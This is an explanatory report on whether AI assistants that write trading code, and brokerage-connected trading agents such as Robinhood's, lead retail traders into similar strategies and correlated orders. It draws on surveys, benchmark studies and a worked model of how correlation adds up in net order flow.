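# AI-Generated Trading Code and Correlated Positions Among Retail Traders

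## How retail traders use AI to write and run trading strategies

Retail traders are individuals who trade their own money through a broker or an exchange. Many now ask AI assistants (chatbots and coding tools built on large language models) what to buy, have them write trading programs, or let them place trades. A few companies make the assistants that most people use, so unconnected traders may be running nearly identical rules. It is still unclear whether their positions move together as a result, and whether this distorts prices or hurts the traders.

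Suppose several thousand people each ask an AI assistant for "a profitable trading bot" over one weekend, copy the code it returns, link it to a brokerage account and leave it running on Monday. If the assistant gave them all much the same rule, a single price move that day could trigger thousands of orders in the same direction. But similar programs may watch different stocks, or trade the same stocks in amounts too small to matter. Even a large crowd trading in one direction can help the market, for instance by buying when others are desperate to sell. Evidence of similar code is therefore not enough to show that traders hold similar positions, and evidence of similar positions is not enough to show harm to the market.

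In *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying*, a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, a computational hydrologist who had never traded anything describes building an automated platform with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The hydrologist described the desired behaviour in plain language, and the tool wrote the code. The platform connects to three exchanges, reads news, Reddit and Twitter, uses a language model to judge when a price is wrong, and trades on prediction markets (where people bet on events) around the clock without supervision. The hydrologist argues that thousands of such systems, built on the same few models, will reach the same conclusions at the same time. That may be right, but the column doesn't measure how similar their trades are.

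### Orders, positions and market depth

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order executes immediately at the best available price, while a limit order executes only at a stated price or better. The trader's resulting holding is a position, which is long if it gains when the price rises and short if it gains when the price falls. A strategy is a set of rules that turns information into orders, such as "buy when the stock has dropped 2% in a day, sell when it has recovered". A backtest runs the strategy on past prices to see how it would have done. To have a program send orders automatically, the trader needs a broker connection, which gives software access to the account.

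Leverage means trading with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 and borrows another $1,000 holds $2,000 of stock, so a 10% fall costs them 20% of their own money. If the loss grows large enough, the broker demands more cash or sells the position at whatever price it can get.

Market depth is how much a trader can buy or sell before the price moves noticeably. Suppose sellers offer 500 shares at $10.00, 500 more at $10.05 and 1,000 at $10.10. One person who buys 100 shares pays $10.00 and barely affects the price. If twenty people each send that order in the same second, the first five pay $10.00, the next five pay $10.05 and the last ten pay $10.10. The price rises 1%, although no one placed an unusual order. An ordinary backtest misses this effect because it assumes the trader could have bought at the recorded price. Each of the twenty could have tested the same rule on the same price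 history and found the same large profit, without accounting for the other nineteen orders.

### Advice, fixed code and trading agents

The least automated way to use an AI assistant is to ask it for advice. The assistant explains a company's accounts or suggests a stock, and the trader decides what to do. OpenAI's finance features for ChatGPT worked this way in the spring of 2026. The Decoder reported that users could give the chatbot access to their financial data and ask for analysis, but it could not trade. The main danger to the user is a wrong or outdated answer. Identical advice can still push people toward the same trades, but they act on it at different times and in different amounts, and some ignore it.

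When an AI assistant generates a trading strategy, it writes the rules as code once, and the code then runs without further decisions by the model. Two users' strategies can differ because of their prompts, chance in the model's output, and any edits they make to the code. Once running, identical programs that watch the same stock on the same data feed will consistently send the same orders at nearly the same time, including any orders caused by a bug. Because the rules don't change between runs, their owner can also read them, test them and know what they will do the next day.

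A trading agent is a language model that repeatedly decides on and places trades for its user. It can take in news that fixed rules don't cover, but it can also misread that news. A backtest is a weak guide to how it will trade, since the model may answer the same question differently next week. This randomness in each decision should make two users' trades differ somewhat. But the company that runs the model can also replace it with a new version, and then every account that relies on it changes behaviour at the same time, without any action by the owners. The hydrologist's platform is a trading agent, although an assistant wrote its code, because a language model makes the judgements while it runs.

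### How an agent reaches a brokerage account

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a large US retail broker, launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a Robinhood account (Robinhood, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs operate other software. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer picks an AI platform, such as Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor or Grok, adds Robinhood's link to it, signs in on a desktop computer, and opens a separate "Agentic" account. The agent can trade only in that account and only with money the customer moves into it, but it can read balances, positions and order history across all of the customer's Robinhood accounts.

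The agent then has a short list of tools. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes tools for fetching live quotes for up to 20 stocks at a time, simulating an order to see any warnings, placing the order and cancelling it. At launch, the service covered only shares. Robinhood suggested, among other uses, that an active trader could backtest a mean-reversion strategy, which bets that a price far from its average will return to it, and then set it to buy and sell automatically. This use is somewhere between fixed code and a trading agent, and the broker's records alone might not show which of the two a given account was running.

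Agents can preview an order before placing it, but a customer who has told the agent to act without asking gets no chance to review it. Customers receive a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that the customer bears the losses. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell point out on LexBlog that such terms leave open who, if anyone, counts as the investment adviser when an agent picks the trades. Members of Congress have also written a letter about the accounts.

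In May, Robinhood wanted early adopters of its trading agents to bring their own tools, product vice-president Abhishek Fatehpuria told Fortune (2026). On its 27 October earnings call, the company said that agents now run inside its own app. Chief executive Vlad Tenev explained that customers no longer need an outside tool such as Claude Code, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He also promoted agents that help customers understand investments and trade, as PYMNTS reported in *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026).

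In the latest figures, from the same remarks, customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, or about 0.06% of the roughly $400 billion in total assets on the platform. Tenev did not give the number of accounts or their trading volume in his opening remarks. Volume would be a better guide to any effect on prices, because an agent that trades all day can turn over the same money many times.

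The move into the app also matters because the broker may choose the model, whereas a customer who brings an outside agent chooses among several. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms under which employees tested the in-app agent before release, specified one fixed model from Anthropic for all testers. Testers could switch off trade approvals and create automations that ran as often as every minute. The public version may well differ, since these terms covered a staff trial and allow for a choice of models later. Still, a broker with millions of customers and one default model would create the shared source that the weekend example assumed.

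### How many traders use AI, and for what

Published figures for AI use in investing range from 14% to 78% because the surveys asked different people different questions. YouGov surveyed 854 American investors without a financial adviser on 26 June 2026, and 14% said they use AI to learn about investment products or strategies. The figure was 25% among Generation Z and 4% among baby boomers. InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026) reports that 78.3% of 2,100 people in 19 countries use AI tools to support investment decisions. That survey came from BridgeWise, a company that sells AI for investing.

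Surveys commonly put the share of retail investors who have used AI for investing at between a half and two-thirds. In a global survey by the accounting firm EY, 49% had used it for savings or investment decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026). An Investing.com survey of 938 US investors, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026), gives a total of 62%, including 11 points for people who had tried AI once or twice. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports a survey on 24 July 2026 of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or might buy some within a year. Four in five had used AI for help with investing, and around two-thirds did so occasionally or regularly. 38% thought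 it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone.

Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower AI use. In Finimize's *40% of retail investors use AI for research weekly* (2026), only 40% of the 2,808 investors surveyed used it that often. eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025) found that 30% of 1,000 American retail investors used AI to pick or alter their investments, up from about 17% a year before. The release's headline figure of 58% seems to include another 28% who were only open to the idea.

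Retail traders use AI mostly for research. In the Investing.com poll, 62% used it to research stocks, 34% to generate trading ideas and 22% to help with portfolio decisions. Wealthier and older investors are more cautious. Only 5% of 1,050 Americans aged 35 to 60 with portfolios of at least $500,000 said they act on AI recommendations without doing their own research or consulting an expert, according to DIY Investor's *88% of Experienced American Investors with $500K+ Portfolios Refuse to Let AI* (2025).

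Nobody seems to have published a count of retail traders who run AI-written code. The closest figure comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, for which the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026. About 16% used AI for some personal finance task. Of those, 72% had it summarise or explain, 61% had it suggest what to do, and 14%, or roughly 2% of everyone surveyed, gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. This last group is a poor proxy for people who run trading bots, because it includes people who let an AI monitor their household budget and may leave out those who copy code from a chat window and run it themselves. But the survey does suggest that far fewer people delegate financial tasks to AI than ask it for explanations or suggestions.

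Willingness to use AI also falls as the AI gains autonomy. When Yonder described an AI for saving and investing, 34% of respondents said they would use one that only makes suggestions, 28% one that acts with permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone within preset goals. If even some of that 20% followed through, the total would soon be much larger than Robinhood's $250 million.

AI use is much more common in some parts of the market. The hydrologist's column cites an estimate by the analytics platform LayerHub that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. One person can open many wallets, so the share of traders using agents is presumably lower.

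### Monoculture, herding and common response

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so that their errors coincide. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool, choosing one after the other in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either a shared algorithm or its own evaluator.

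A small example with invented numbers shows how it happens. There are three candidates, one strong and two weak, and the algorithm is slightly the better judge:

| Place given to the strong candidate | Shared algorithm | Firm's own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 50% |
| Second | 25% | 30% |
| Last | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first and second choices, so the strong candidate gets a job unless the algorithm ranked that person last, which gives an 80% chance. Now suppose each firm uses its own evaluator, and the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. The first firm hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm chooses between the strong candidate and one weak one, and its evaluator prefers the strong one 65% of the time (the 50% of cases where it ranks that person first, plus half of the 30% where it ranks them second).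 The strong candidate's total chance of a job is therefore 50% plus half of 65%, or 82.5%. The firms do better together with the less accurate evaluators because the second firm makes an independent judgment instead of taking the algorithm's next choice.

Neither firm has a reason to go back, however. When both firms use their own evaluators, each has a 41.3% chance of hiring the strong candidate. If one switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 44.4%. Its rival then has a 40% chance if it switches too and 39.6% if it doesn't, so it also switches. Both end up at 40%, below where they started, even though each made the sensible choice.

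The result carries over to trading only in part. A candidate takes one job, but any number of traders can buy the same stock. They compete for a good price, and the twentieth buyer in the market-depth example pays more because earlier buyers had the same idea. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also leaves out prices, borrowed money and forced selling. It shows that better individual decisions can produce a worse joint result. How often that happens in a market depends on how similar the traders' errors are and how much money is traded on those errors.

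Monoculture is easy to confuse with herding, partly because people use "herding" for any case of traders acting alike. In the narrow sense, traders herd when they set aside their own information to follow others, as when someone who thinks a stock is overpriced buys it because everybody else is buying. Common response doesn't require traders to watch each other. Two thousand bots that each buy after a 2% fall act together because they share a rule and respond to the same price, and their owners may not know that the others exist. In the Investing.com poll, 24% of investors said they worry about "market herding" from AI. By these definitions, much of what they fear would be common response.

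Herding and common response end under different conditions. Herders who hold a position against their own judgement may drop it as soon as a little contrary news appears, and they would stop herding altogether if nobody could see anyone else's trades. Hiding the trades would not affect the two thousand bots, which stop buying when the price signal disappears or their owners switch them off. An owner who believes the idea was their own has no special reason to switch the bot off. Trading agents can blur the distinction. One of the prompts Robinhood suggests has the agent study news and "social sentiment", meaning what other people are saying about a stock. An agent that buys because a forum is enthusiastic follows the crowd on its user's behalf, and if thousands of users give their agents that same prompt, the herding is itself a common response.

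## Why AI assistants write similar strategies

Common response needs a shared rule. Nobody in the weekend example agreed on one, but the assistant can supply it. A request for "a profitable trading bot" leaves out nearly everything a program needs to run: which stock to trade, where to get prices, what signal to act on, how much to buy and when to exit a losing trade. The assistant fills in these details, and if it does so the same way for thousands of people, their programs will match.

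### What a vague request leaves open

When the user hasn't specified what to trade, an assistant has to choose an example stock, and large technology companies are the obvious candidates. Researchers choose them too. *SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) both test how well language models turn trading ideas into code, and each uses five American stocks. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla are in both, and the fifth is Amazon in one and Nvidia in the other. Both benchmarks also include Bitcoin and Ether.

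The program then needs price data. Both teams took their American stock prices from Yahoo Finance, as did Chen and Kawashima (2025), who had a language model write trading formulas in *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO*. Anyone can download these prices for free with a few lines of Python, so a beginner has little reason to pay for another source.

Next the program needs a signal. Simple strategies mostly rely on technical indicators, which are numbers computed from past prices or trading volumes. *Retail Trader's Ruin* (2026), a study of signals popular with retail traders, includes these textbook settings:

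| Indicator | Textbook setting | What it measures | A common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength index (RSI) | 14 days, levels 30 and 70 | How much of the recent price movement was upward | Buy below 30, sell above 70 |
| Moving-average crossover | 50 and 200 days | Whether recent prices are above their long-run level | Buy when the 50-day average rises above the 200-day one, sell when it falls below |
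| MACD | 12, 26 and 9 days | The gap between a faster and a slower average | Buy when the gap rises above its own 9-day average, sell when it falls below |
| Bollinger Bands | 20 days, 2 standard deviations | How far the price is from its recent average, given its usual swings | Buy below the lower band, sell at the average |

RSI compares the average gain with the average loss over the period:

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + average gain / average loss)

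Suppose that over 14 days a share's rises add up to $3 and its falls to $7. The ratio is 3/7 and the RSI is 30, because rises made up 30% of all the movement. The textbook term for a share at that level is "oversold", and the program buys on the expectation of a rebound. J. Welles Wilder introduced the index in 1978, and practitioners usually keep the levels at 30 and 70, according to *Advanced Strategies of Portfolio Management in the Heston Market Model* (2020), though they can choose others. The RSI strategy in *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about trading for AI agents, buys only below 10, when rises make up less than 10% of the movement, and sells only above 90.

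A moving average is the mean closing price over a set number of recent days. The 50-day average follows recent prices more closely than the 200-day average, which hardly changes in a week. A golden cross occurs when the 50-day average rises above the 200-day average, and a death cross occurs when it falls back below. RSI and crossover rules often give opposite signals, since RSI rules signal a buy after a fall and crossover rules signal one after a long rise. If an assistant gave half its users one rule and half the other, some users would be selling to the others.

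The remaining gaps are the size of the trade and the stop-loss, a rule that sells once the price has fallen by a set percentage. In the sample strategy that Cao and colleagues publish, the stop-loss is 10% below the purchase price, and the program puts either all of its money into the stock or none. A finished bot of this kind may be only thirty lines long. Each day it downloads Apple's latest price, computes the RSI, and applies rules that the user's one-sentence request did not specify: it spends all its cash if the RSI is below 30, and sells if the RSI is above 70 or the loss reaches 10%.

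Assistants return the textbook numbers for several reasons. A language model tends to produce what is common in its training text, and trading tutorials often repeat these settings. Three popular Python packages, TA-Lib, pandas-ta and Backtrader, also compute RSI over 14 periods by default. Developers can write the convention into a product as well. The prompt for the trading agent in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) includes an instruction to look for "RSI crossing above 70 or below 30". Everyone who uses a product like that gets the same levels, whichever model it runs on.

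Default settings make traders' strategies more likely to match. Suppose 90% of the people who receive an RSI strategy get the 14-day version. Two of them picked at random would use the same period at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), compared with about 4% if each period were drawn at random from 5 to 30 days. The 90% is hypothetical, because nobody seems to have counted how often the popular assistants return each setting.

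### Tuning on the same prices

Many users will ask the assistant to make the first version of their bot more profitable, and it often responds by writing a search. The program tries, say, every RSI period from 5 to 30 days with five different buying levels, runs a backtest for each of the 130 combinations and keeps the one that made the most money. Because this calculation contains no randomness, everyone who searches the same combinations over the same five years of Apple prices gets the same result, even if their first versions were different. If the search covers several indicators, it also determines which indicator the bot uses.

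But tuning can also make strategies differ. Which of 130 backtests comes out best depends heavily on luck, so a modest change in the dates may favor a quite different setting, and someone who searches in June may end up with a different bot from someone who searches in December. How similar traders' strategies become depends on how many people pick the same stock, dates and list of combinations. An assistant that fills in all three by default makes such overlap more likely. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of tuning, so its size is unknown.

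### Repairing code with the same feedback

Generated trading code often fails at first. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing Backtrader programs from 400 written descriptions of strategies. To pass, a program had to run, place at least one trade on past prices, and match the description, as judged by another language model. The two strongest models passed on 76% and 70% of first attempts. With an error report after each failure and up to ten attempts, the best models passed on 95–98% of the descriptions.

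Much of this repair doesn't change what a strategy does. Treating a whole series of prices in Backtrader as a single true-or-false value caused errors in 13.1% of first attempts. Two traders who paste the resulting error message into the chat will probably get the same correction, but their trading rules will remain as different as before.

Feedback about trades, however, could pull unusual strategies back towards the textbook. In 17.8% of first attempts, the program ran but never traded. If a bot waits for the RSI to drop below 10 and it never does, the simplest fix is to raise the threshold, and 30 is the familiar choice. This effect is only a conjecture, because Khoroshilov and colleagues scored the programs for correctness and did not compare them with one another.

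Cao and colleagues did compare programs, but only for three of the 17 models and one of the 12 well-known strategies in their study. The models were GPT-5.2 and o3 from OpenAI and Grok 4 Fast from xAI, and the strategy was the Bollinger rule in the table above, with its 10% stop-loss. After each round, the models received test scores, error reports, earlier code and reviews written by other models, and they could change at most 50 lines. The three programs were 95.4% similar by the second round of repair and byte-for-byte identical by the third.

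This is convergence in implementation. Cao and colleagues specified the strategy in advance, down to the 20 days and the two standard deviations, and penalised any program that altered it, so the result doesn't show whether three assistants would have come up with the same idea. They also don't define their similarity measure. The models may have copied from the shared reviews and earlier code, whereas two traders at home don't normally see each other's drafts.

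The written rules were supposed to stay the same throughout, but the implementation still had a large effect on the trades. After the first round, GPT-5.2's program made 16 trades and gained 11.0%. After the second, each of the three programs made one trade and lost 4.57%, and after the third, each made 12 trades and gained 22.2%. Two bots that follow the same description can therefore trade very differently, and repair can remove that difference. The 22.2% gain is poor evidence of future profit because the last prompt included the earlier results and a request for a return of at least 10%.

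People may also settle for a simpler strategy when the code for an ambitious one keeps failing. In the first round, 88.2% of programs for a moving-average crossover passed every check, compared with 35.3% for a strategy that tries to beat a stock index by holding more of some of its stocks and less of others. The models tested date from around the turn of 2026, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap.

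### How much variety the models produce

The choice of assistant begins to matter when a user leaves more of the strategy for the model to decide. Zhang and colleagues sent 903 requests to six models from five companies. Of these, 633 came from sources such as brokerage reports and platforms for quantitative investors. The other 270 were artificial. Some stated every rule, some left out the parameters, and some gave only a goal. Each model answered each of the 633 sourced requests five times, and each artificial one five times at each of two settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its output. That made 35,190 programs, which the researchers ran on five years of daily prices for seven assets.

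The Sharpe ratio measures a strategy's return relative to how much that return varies. When the request stated every rule, the six models' average Sharpe ratios lay within 0.029 of one another. When the request left out parameters, the range grew to 0.238. When it gave only a goal, the range was 0.405, about 14 times as wide as when it stated every rule.

Each model's strategies had a characteristic level of risk, which Zhang and colleagues call a "risk personality", and it persisted across stocks, cryptocurrencies and repeated runs. When given only a goal, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote strategies with more than twice the volatility of GPT-5.2's (0.334 against 0.143). Traders who use different assistants should therefore have more varied strategies than traders who all use the same one.

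When an assistant answered the same request again, its results typically varied about a tenth as much as they did between different requests. This suggests that people who send one assistant similar requests get strategies that perform alike. Those strategies might still trade on different days, since two programs can earn the same Sharpe ratio while holding the stock in different months. Zhang and colleagues' main results concern performance, so they don't show whether the trades coincide.

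The best measurements of variety in the code itself come from outside finance. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) asked each of 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems. They counted the distinct methods with the Vendi score, which calculates an effective number of different solutions from the similarities between them. Fifty solutions in five equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, would score 5. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, although there were typically only about 25 per problem. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84.

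Pooling solutions from all 24 models helped less than one might expect, and their score of 6.69 was still far below the human figure. The models also tended to favour whichever method was more popular among human programmers (correlation about 0.7), which suggests that training on similar text gave them similar tendencies. Switching to another company's assistant may therefore change a strategy's level of risk without changing its method much.

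Unlike a contest problem, a request for a profitable trading bot has no right answer that a computer can check. Developers train models to find the right answers to contest problems, which rewards one reliable method. For trading bots, models might write more varied strategies or fall back on textbook ones, and the contest results don't show which.

Chen and Kawashima provide a rare measure of overlap among trading signals written by a model. They asked a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 50 formulas to predict share prices from prices, volumes, news sentiment and indicators much like those in the table. The model's printed reasoning emphasized that every formula should be unique. For each of five companies, they later removed formulas until no two had a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7. This left only 10 of the 50 formulas for Toyota, 13 for Apple, 14 each for HSBC and Pepsi,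 and 18 for Tencent.

Some of the overlap is visible in the formulas themselves. The first formula copies the structure of the example in the prompt, including its coefficient of 0.5, and swaps one ingredient. Formulas 25 and 39 are identical, and both measure the distance between the two Bollinger Bands. But this was a single batch from one model, and the fixed list of ingredients made some overlap unavoidable, since any two formulas built mainly on average prices will follow the price. There is also no count of how many human-written formulas would pass the same filter.

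Models can also produce trading signals directly, without writing code. Zhang (2026) reports in *Unanimously Bullish* that when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily buy or sell calls, their errors had a correlation of 0.96. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the non-corrective part of simulated trading was more correlated among more capable models.

### What pushes strategies apart

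Users who know what they want are the most effective source of variety. When Zhang and colleagues stated every rule, the choice of model made almost no difference, so any differences between strategies had to come from the requests. Models mostly follow such requests. In tests by Khoroshilov and colleagues, only 2.7% of first attempts ran, traded and then failed because they didn't match the description. The researchers had worried that a model might return a stock template, such as a moving-average crossover in place of an RSI strategy. The 2.7% excludes programs that crashed earlier, some of which may also not have matched the description.

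Much less is known about how varied ordinary traders' requests are. No published study seems to have collected the strategies that retail traders get with their own prompts and measured how similar they are. *QuantCode-Bench* comes closest, as it includes 183 strategy descriptions from Reddit and 100 from TradingView, a charting site where traders share strategies. But the researchers restructured the descriptions, and people who post strategies online already have an idea, unlike someone who asks for anything profitable. The researchers rated 147 of the 183 Reddit descriptions as easy, so many were presumably simple rules.

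Such a study would also need a comparison group of strategies that traders built without AI. Traders were using Wilder's RSI thresholds of 30 and 70 long before chatbots existed, and people who copy a rule from the same forum also end up with the same strategy. AI assistants make strategies more alike only if they replace choices that were more varied than their own. Human choices clearly were more varied in programming contests, but nobody has shown this for retail trading. It does seem likely that AI has at least increased the number of people who can turn a textbook rule into a running program.

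Asking an assistant for something different works up to a point. Jangra and Muresan had a model write a series of solutions, each time asking for one unlike those before. In the best case, its solutions reached 70.5% of the variety of an equal number of human solutions. Asking for a particular unfamiliar method worked less well. Without guidance, the models' solutions overlapped with the less common human approach 15.4% of the time, and instructions to use it raised this only to 34.7%. A trader who asks for "something unusual" might get a truly different strategy on the tenth try, but most people will presumably stop earlier.

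Strategies can also differ by accident. Jangra and Muresan describe an experiment by Narula and colleagues in which irrelevant details in a prompt, such as a project's name or colour theme, substantially changed which kinds of algorithm a model wrote. If trading requests behave the same way, two people who want the same thing could get different bots because one mentioned a hobby. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations would have many such details, along with useful ones such as the shares the user already owns. Nobody appears to have tested whether memory changes the strategy or only the stock it trades.

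Randomness in a model's output, which is controlled by a setting called temperature, adds less variety to its strategies than might be expected. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the models' overall Sharpe ratios by less than 0.008, though the change was nearer 0.03 for some kinds of request. In the contest experiments, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 added only about one distinct method per problem. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't change the temperature.

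Model updates may become a larger source of variety over time. Generated code doesn't change when the company replaces the model, so bots built at different times over two years will come from many versions. Trading agents all switch versions at once, so updates don't make them more varied.

Private data would be the most reliable way to make strategies differ. Someone who trades on sales figures from their own shop has a signal that no one else can reproduce, whichever assistant wrote the code. Few retail traders have such data, so their assistants use free price data that is available to everyone.

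## How similar code becomes correlated orders

Exchanges receive a bot's orders but not its code, so two similar bots affect a price only through what they buy and sell. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) illustrates this with two funds built by different teams. One relies on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and the other on an ensemble of several models, but both use similar price data and company filings. If both buy the same shares after good news and sell them after losses, they have the same effect on the market despite their different programs. Conversely, identical programs can send largely unrelated orders.

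### Same code, different orders, and the reverse

Suppose two people run the same thirty-line RSI bot, but one points it at Apple and the other at a regional bank. The two stocks will usually fall to an RSI of 30 in different weeks, so the bots will trade at different times.

Two bots that apply the same RSI rule to the same stock can trade differently if one uses daily prices and the other uses hourly prices. A 14-period RSI covers nearly three weeks of trading on daily prices and about two days on hourly prices. When a share has climbed for a month and then drops sharply for two days, the hourly RSI can be under 30 while the daily RSI is still far above it, so the hourly bot buys and the daily bot does nothing.

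A bot's orders also depend on when it started running. One that bought at $100 with a 10% stop-loss sells at $90. An identical bot started a week later, which bought at $94, holds until $84.60. With the share at $88, the same code has left one owner with cash and the other with stock. Bots that wait for an event can differ for much longer. One launched the day before a golden cross buys almost at once, while one launched the day after may wait a year for the next cross. Account size also matters, because a bot that spends all its cash sends an order a hundred times as large from a $50,000 account as from a $500 account.

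Similar signals can also lead to different holdings when traders choose from a long list of stocks. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do trading research, the stock rankings of nine models had an average correlation of 0.47. Yet two models' top-75 lists shared only about nine stocks on average, or 6.1% of the different stocks on the two lists combined. Even the two most similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.94, shared only about 39 of their top 75. Traders buy from the top of a ranking, where small differences decide which stocks make the list.

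Rules that are written differently can be equivalent. One program buys when the 50-day average is higher than it was yesterday. Another buys when today's price is above the price 50 trading days ago. The two may have no code in common, but they always buy on the same days, because each day's average adds the newest price and drops the one from 50 days ago, so it rises exactly when the newest price is the higher of the two. Levine and Pedersen (2016) showed in *Which Trend Is Your Friend?* that rules based on a price's past return and rules based on moving-average crossovers are equivalent in their most general forms. Software that compared the text of such programs would score them as dissimilar.

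### What makes orders coincide

The textbook versions of RSI, MACD and the crossover use daily closing prices. US stock exchanges close at 4 p.m. Eastern time, so every bot that runs on daily prices gets its one new price of the day at about the same time. If the new price triggers a purchase, the order usually waits overnight and executes around 9:30 a.m., when the exchange matches the waiting orders at a single price in an opening auction. Owners therefore end up trading together even if they never thought about the time of day. Backtrader's backtests follow the same convention, executing market orders at the next day's opening price by default.

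Sharing a signal matters more than how often the bots trade. Zhang and colleagues found that all six of their models wrote strategies that typically traded 100–200 times in five years, or 20–40 times a year. Two bots that each traded on 30 random days out of about 250 would trade on the same day fewer than four times a year on average, but if they followed the same daily signal on the same stock, they would trade together on all 30 days.

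Bots that run during the day also often trade at the same moments, because people schedule them at round times. According to *The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026), trading in the most liquid cryptocurrency futures surges at every minute, five-minute and quarter-hour mark, and most strongly on the hour. *Periodicity in Cryptocurrency Volatility and Liquidity* (2021) describes much the same pattern and attributes it to algorithms, possibly amplified by individual traders who follow chart signals. Trades were therefore clustering at round times before AI assistants wrote traders' code. But a burst of volume doesn't show whether the orders are mostly on one side.

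A price move can also trigger many orders at once. Everyone who buys at $50 in the same auction and sets a 10% stop-loss has a stop at $45, and a single trade at that price triggers all of them. People who choose levels by hand also bunch together. Osler (2001) found that stop-loss and take-profit orders in a currency market clustered strongly at round numbers. Dorn, Huberman and Sengmueller (2008) point out in *Correlated Trading and Returns* that one price jump can trigger limit orders to sell that clients placed days or weeks apart. Those limit orders sell into a rising price and tend to hold it back, whereas stop-losses sell into a falling price and can trigger more stops.

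### How correlation adds up

If 20,000 accounts each trade $5,000 of the same stock on a given day, and each is equally likely to buy or sell, they trade $100 million in total. The price responds mainly to their net orders, meaning purchases minus sales.

Call the number of accounts N and the standard deviation of one account's action σ, here $5,000. Pairwise correlation, ρ, measures how closely two accounts' actions move together, on average over all pairs. The variance of the total is the sum of every account's variance and of the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², so:

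Variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average action:

Variance of the average = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of traders, N, grows, because independent choices cancel out. The second term doesn't depend on N, so it remains however many traders there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies this formula to the part of AI agents' trades that doesn't push the price towards fair value.

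If the 20,000 accounts are independent, their net orders have a standard deviation of about $0.7 million (5,000 × √20,000), under 1% of what they trade. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is $31.6 million. Two traders would then be on the same side 55% of the time instead of 50%, a difference they would hardly notice. But if one shared signal causes all of the correlation, about 66% of the accounts, or some 13,200, are on the same side each day.

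The effective number of independent traders is how many unrelated traders would produce the same variance in the average. Setting σ²/n equal to the formula above and solving for n gives:

n = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.1 the result is 10, so net orders vary as much as if ten unrelated people each bought or sold $10 million.

| Pairwise correlation ρ | Two accounts on the same side | Standard deviation of net orders | Effective number of traders |
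|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.7 million | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | $3.2 million | about 950 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | $10.0 million | about 100 |
| 0.025 | 51.25% | $15.8 million | about 40 |
| 0.1 | 55% | $31.6 million | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | $100 million | 1 |

The effective number of independent accounts cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the crowd. Doubling the accounts to 40,000 raises an independent crowd's swings by 41%, to $1.0 million, but doubles the correlated crowd's swings to $63.2 million. For Zhang's three models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96, the same formula gives 1.03 independent voters.

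Professional investors provide a benchmark for ρ. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) estimated a correlation of about 0.025 between the directions of different asset managers' orders in the same stock on the same day. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review, considers similar strategies probably the most important reason for this correlation. The 0.1 in the example is an assumption, and the correlation among a crowd of retail traders could be much higher or lower.

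Switching some traders to another company's assistant lowers ρ only to the extent that the assistant caused the correlation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* divides the variation in agents' trades into a part that everyone shares, a part that only users of one model family share, and a part unique to each agent. With invented shares of 5%, 10% and 85%, two users of the same assistant have a correlation of 0.15, and users of different assistants 0.05. Two equally popular assistants then give an average ρ of 0.10, and ten give 0.06, which raises the effective number of traders only from 10 to about 17. Even an unlimited number of assistants would not raise it above 20. In the paper's simulated market, the part that everyone shared came mainly from the agents' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or stock at similar moments whichever model they used.

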